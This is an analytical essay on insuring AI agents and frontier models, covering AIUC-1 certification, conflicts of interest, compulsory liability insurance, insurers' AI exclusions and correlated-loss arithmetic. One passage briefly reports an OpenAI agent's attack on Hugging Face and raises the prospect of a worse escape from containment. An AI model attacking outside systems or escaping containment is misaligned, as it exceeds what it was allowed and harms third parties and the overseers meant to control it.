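Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as a voluntary standard that "can be paired" with an insurance policy, so certification does not automatically include coverage. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy lets businesses insure the actions of agents they run on its platform, according to FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents*. AIUC could show how much a certificate matters to underwriters by publishing the difference in premiums between certified and uncertified agents.

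Marine underwriters, who founded ship classification for the same reason, have much more power over shipowners than AIUC has over AI companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of oil tankers, which must carry liability insurance to use nearly all major oil terminals. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. By contrast, AI companies can still sell uninsured agents to any willing buyer.

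### One company with several jobs

AIUC writes the standard, helps clients prepare, issues the certificates and arranges insurance. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani promoted this combination with Schellman in Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*. According to the podcast's notes, insurance gives the tester "skin in the game".

That is true only if the tester loses money when a certified agent causes harm. The podcast notes link AIUC's insurance to Lloyd's of London, where groups of investors carry the risks. If those investors pay the claims while AIUC earns fees, AIUC risks its reputation and future business but not much of its capital. If a certified company buys no policy, nobody in the arrangement pays for a bad certificate. Schellman and Sensiba are separate firms, so the insurance does not necessarily expose them to losses either.

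Tying certification to insurance could make audits less informative. Insurers can refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy. A company that expects its insurer to read the audit report therefore has a reason to hide its weaknesses from the auditor.

AIUC also advises the companies it certifies, which creates a conflict of interest, though using outside auditors reduces it. AIUC could reduce it further by taking a fixed share of the losses on every policy it arranges and publishing the size of that share.

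### The case for making insurance compulsory

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants insurers to do the job that the FRONTIER Act would give to licensed verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares those verifiers, whom developers would choose and pay, to the credit rating agencies that competed to approve bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need experts who could check their technical judgements. Weil argues that a government with such experts would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

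Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because people who buy toasters are usually the ones who might get burned, so they demand safe products. Many of the people a frontier model could harm have never bought anything from its developer.

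Under Weil's proposal, the government would require developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and check that the insurers could pay. The insurers would either assess developers themselves or hire outside evaluators to do it. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole developer instead of a single model. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment, but minor updates would not. Developers would get no legal immunity in return.

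Weil admits that this works poorly for the worst disasters. An insurer with $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $16 trillion, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep some public oversight.

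This concession matters because the FRONTIER Act covers property damage only above $1 billion, while CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million. Weil's insurers would therefore have the strongest incentives below the threshold at which the Act's verifiers start work. Weil answers that the same precautions help prevent both smaller and larger harms. Better containment, for example, would have helped prevent the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and would also make a much worse escape less likely. This argument is persuasive for security and containment, but less so for dangers such as help with biological weapons, where small insured losses may give little warning.

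### What supporters of verifiers can reply

One reply, made by a supporter of the FRONTIER Act in Fortune (2026), is that insurers need verifiers before they can insure anything. CSIS agrees, and its paper recommends licensing verifiers because insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Weil accepts that insurers could hire outside evaluators, so the disagreement is about who should choose and pay the evaluators.

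Developers would choose their insurers too, and competition for clients can make insurers lenient. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires because a more thorough inspection might drive clients to a competitor. A lenient insurer eventually loses money on its mistakes, while a lenient verifier may not. But a developer looking for the cheapest policy will tend to find the insurer that most underestimates the developer's risk, and the government may discover the mistake only when that insurer cannot pay claims.

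A simpler remedy for the verifiers' conflict of interest, proposed in a plan published by Tech Policy Press, is a common fund that would choose and pay them. They would then have no commercial tie to the developer. The fund would not lose money on a bad assessment, but it also wouldn't need to put a price on a catastrophe.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, accepts part of the criticism. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it generally favours a competitive market in which AI companies opt in. But it acknowledges that such a market is less suitable for catastrophic risk, where it supports compulsory verification.

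### Would insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurers would do much to reduce AI risk, and base their case on two decades of cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers lacked figures on how often attacks happened and what they cost. When insurers did collect figures, attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

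Insurers also struggled to tell well-defended companies from poorly defended ones. They mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Some insurers found it easier to reduce lawsuits than attacks. The lawyers they supplied sometimes kept details of an incident out of the records, which made it harder to learn which safeguards had failed.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) is the main reply. Cristian Trout is now a research fellow at AIUC, which would benefit if people accepted the paper's argument, though the research predates his job there. The Institute for Law & AI published both sides.

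Trout argues that the shortage of data on past losses is a less serious problem for AI insurance because insurers can test AI systems cheaply and use the results to price coverage. They could not stage a meltdown to price coverage for the first nuclear power plants. AIUC uses test results for pricing, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Tests can measure how often an agent gives a wrong refund, but they are much less informative about how often criminals will attack it or how much a court will award.

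Trout also points out that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size would make rapid expansion more expensive, though it would slow careful and reckless developers of the same size equally.

Trout cites nuclear power as evidence. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate had the right order of magnitude, which shows that insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster with very little data. But reactor designs changed slowly, so an estimate stayed useful for years.

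The two sides partly agree. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to manage some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to collect data on. Trout agrees that insurers may pay for lawyers instead of safety unless the law requires companies to disclose incidents. Such a requirement would therefore be useful whichever side is right.

### Insurers start to leave AI out

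Most business insurance policies have no wording specific to AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. In January 2026, a unit of Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. It also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests.

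An approved exclusion allows an insurer to remove AI from a policy but doesn't require it to. The next round of renewals will show how many insurers use the option. Meanwhile, other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and found that this new cover is splitting by type of loss. A business may therefore need several policies and still have gaps between them. According to CSIS, the specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

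The Trump administration now favours using legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Exclusions also complicate this approach, because if insurers refuse to cover that liability, a victim can collect only what the AI company itself can pay.

### A thousand ships and a thousand firms

AI risk is harder to price than shipping risk, partly because there are few past losses and models change quickly. A third difficulty, which would remain even if an insurer knew the exact risk, is that a fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but cannot price a fault of this kind, AI Central reports.

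Consider an insurer with 1,000 ships, using invented figures. Each ship has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a $10 million loss, and the losses are independent. The expected cost is:

1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million a year

Another insurer covers 1,000 firms that all use the same AI model. There is a 1 per cent chance per year that a fault in the model costs every firm $10 million. The expected cost is the same:

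0.01 × 1,000 × $10 million = $100 million a year

Assume that each insurer holds enough money for a very bad year, and that investors want 8 per cent a year on whatever it holds above the expected cost:

| | 1,000 ships | 1,000 firms, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | About 10 losses, $100 million | No losses |
| Very bad year (about 1 in 100) | 18 losses, $180 million | 1,000 losses, $10 billion |
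| Money held above the expected cost | $80 million | $9.9 billion |
| Annual cost of holding it | $6.4 million | $792 million |
| Break-even premium per customer | $106,400 | $892,000 |

Each firm would have to pay more than eight times as much as each shipowner for the same expected loss. Many firms would refuse, and many insurers would rather exclude the risk than hold $10 billion to cover it.

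The AI insurer also learns much more slowly. After ten years, the ship insurer has seen about 100 losses and can estimate the risk well, while the AI insurer has a 90 per cent chance of having seen none. Even if the true risk were 3 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, the AI insurer would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no losses in that time. Its customers would also have replaced the model many times by then.

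Spreading customers across several models reduces the loss from a single failure. If the 1,000 firms were divided equally among four models that failed independently, one failure would cost $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion. That is still almost 14 times the cost of the ship insurer's very bad year, and models from different developers may share a weakness.

Ship losses are not completely independent either, because a war can endanger many ships at once. Marine insurers may then withdraw cover, much as AI insurers are starting to do. CSIS notes that insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran.

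The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan warn that when an AI tool repeats a mistake, insurers and customers may disagree about whether the losses count as one claim or many. Suppose a tool makes the same $50,000 error for 200 clients, and the customer covers the first $100,000 of each claim before the insurer pays up to $5 million. The insurer pays nothing if each error is a separate claim, but the full $5 million if they are all one claim.

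### Who would pay for the worst year?

Several proposals would spread the largest losses more widely. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Weil suggests every frontier developer pay a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a serious accident at any reactor. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers.

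Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like the clubs through which shipowners insure themselves. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and AIUC's chief executive Rune Kvist, develops the idea for frontier AI companies. Member companies would enforce common standards, review one another's incidents and jointly fund safety research.

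Shipowners' clubs can spread a loss over thousands of ships, but in a mutual of five AI developers, each would bear $2 billion of a $10 billion loss. Trout accepts that pooling does little for such rare and enormous losses, and expects the main benefit to come from members monitoring one another. Each developer would have a strong reason to object when a rival took risks, since it might have to help pay for the losses. But it would need to know about those risks, and these companies already redact evidence that might help their competitors.
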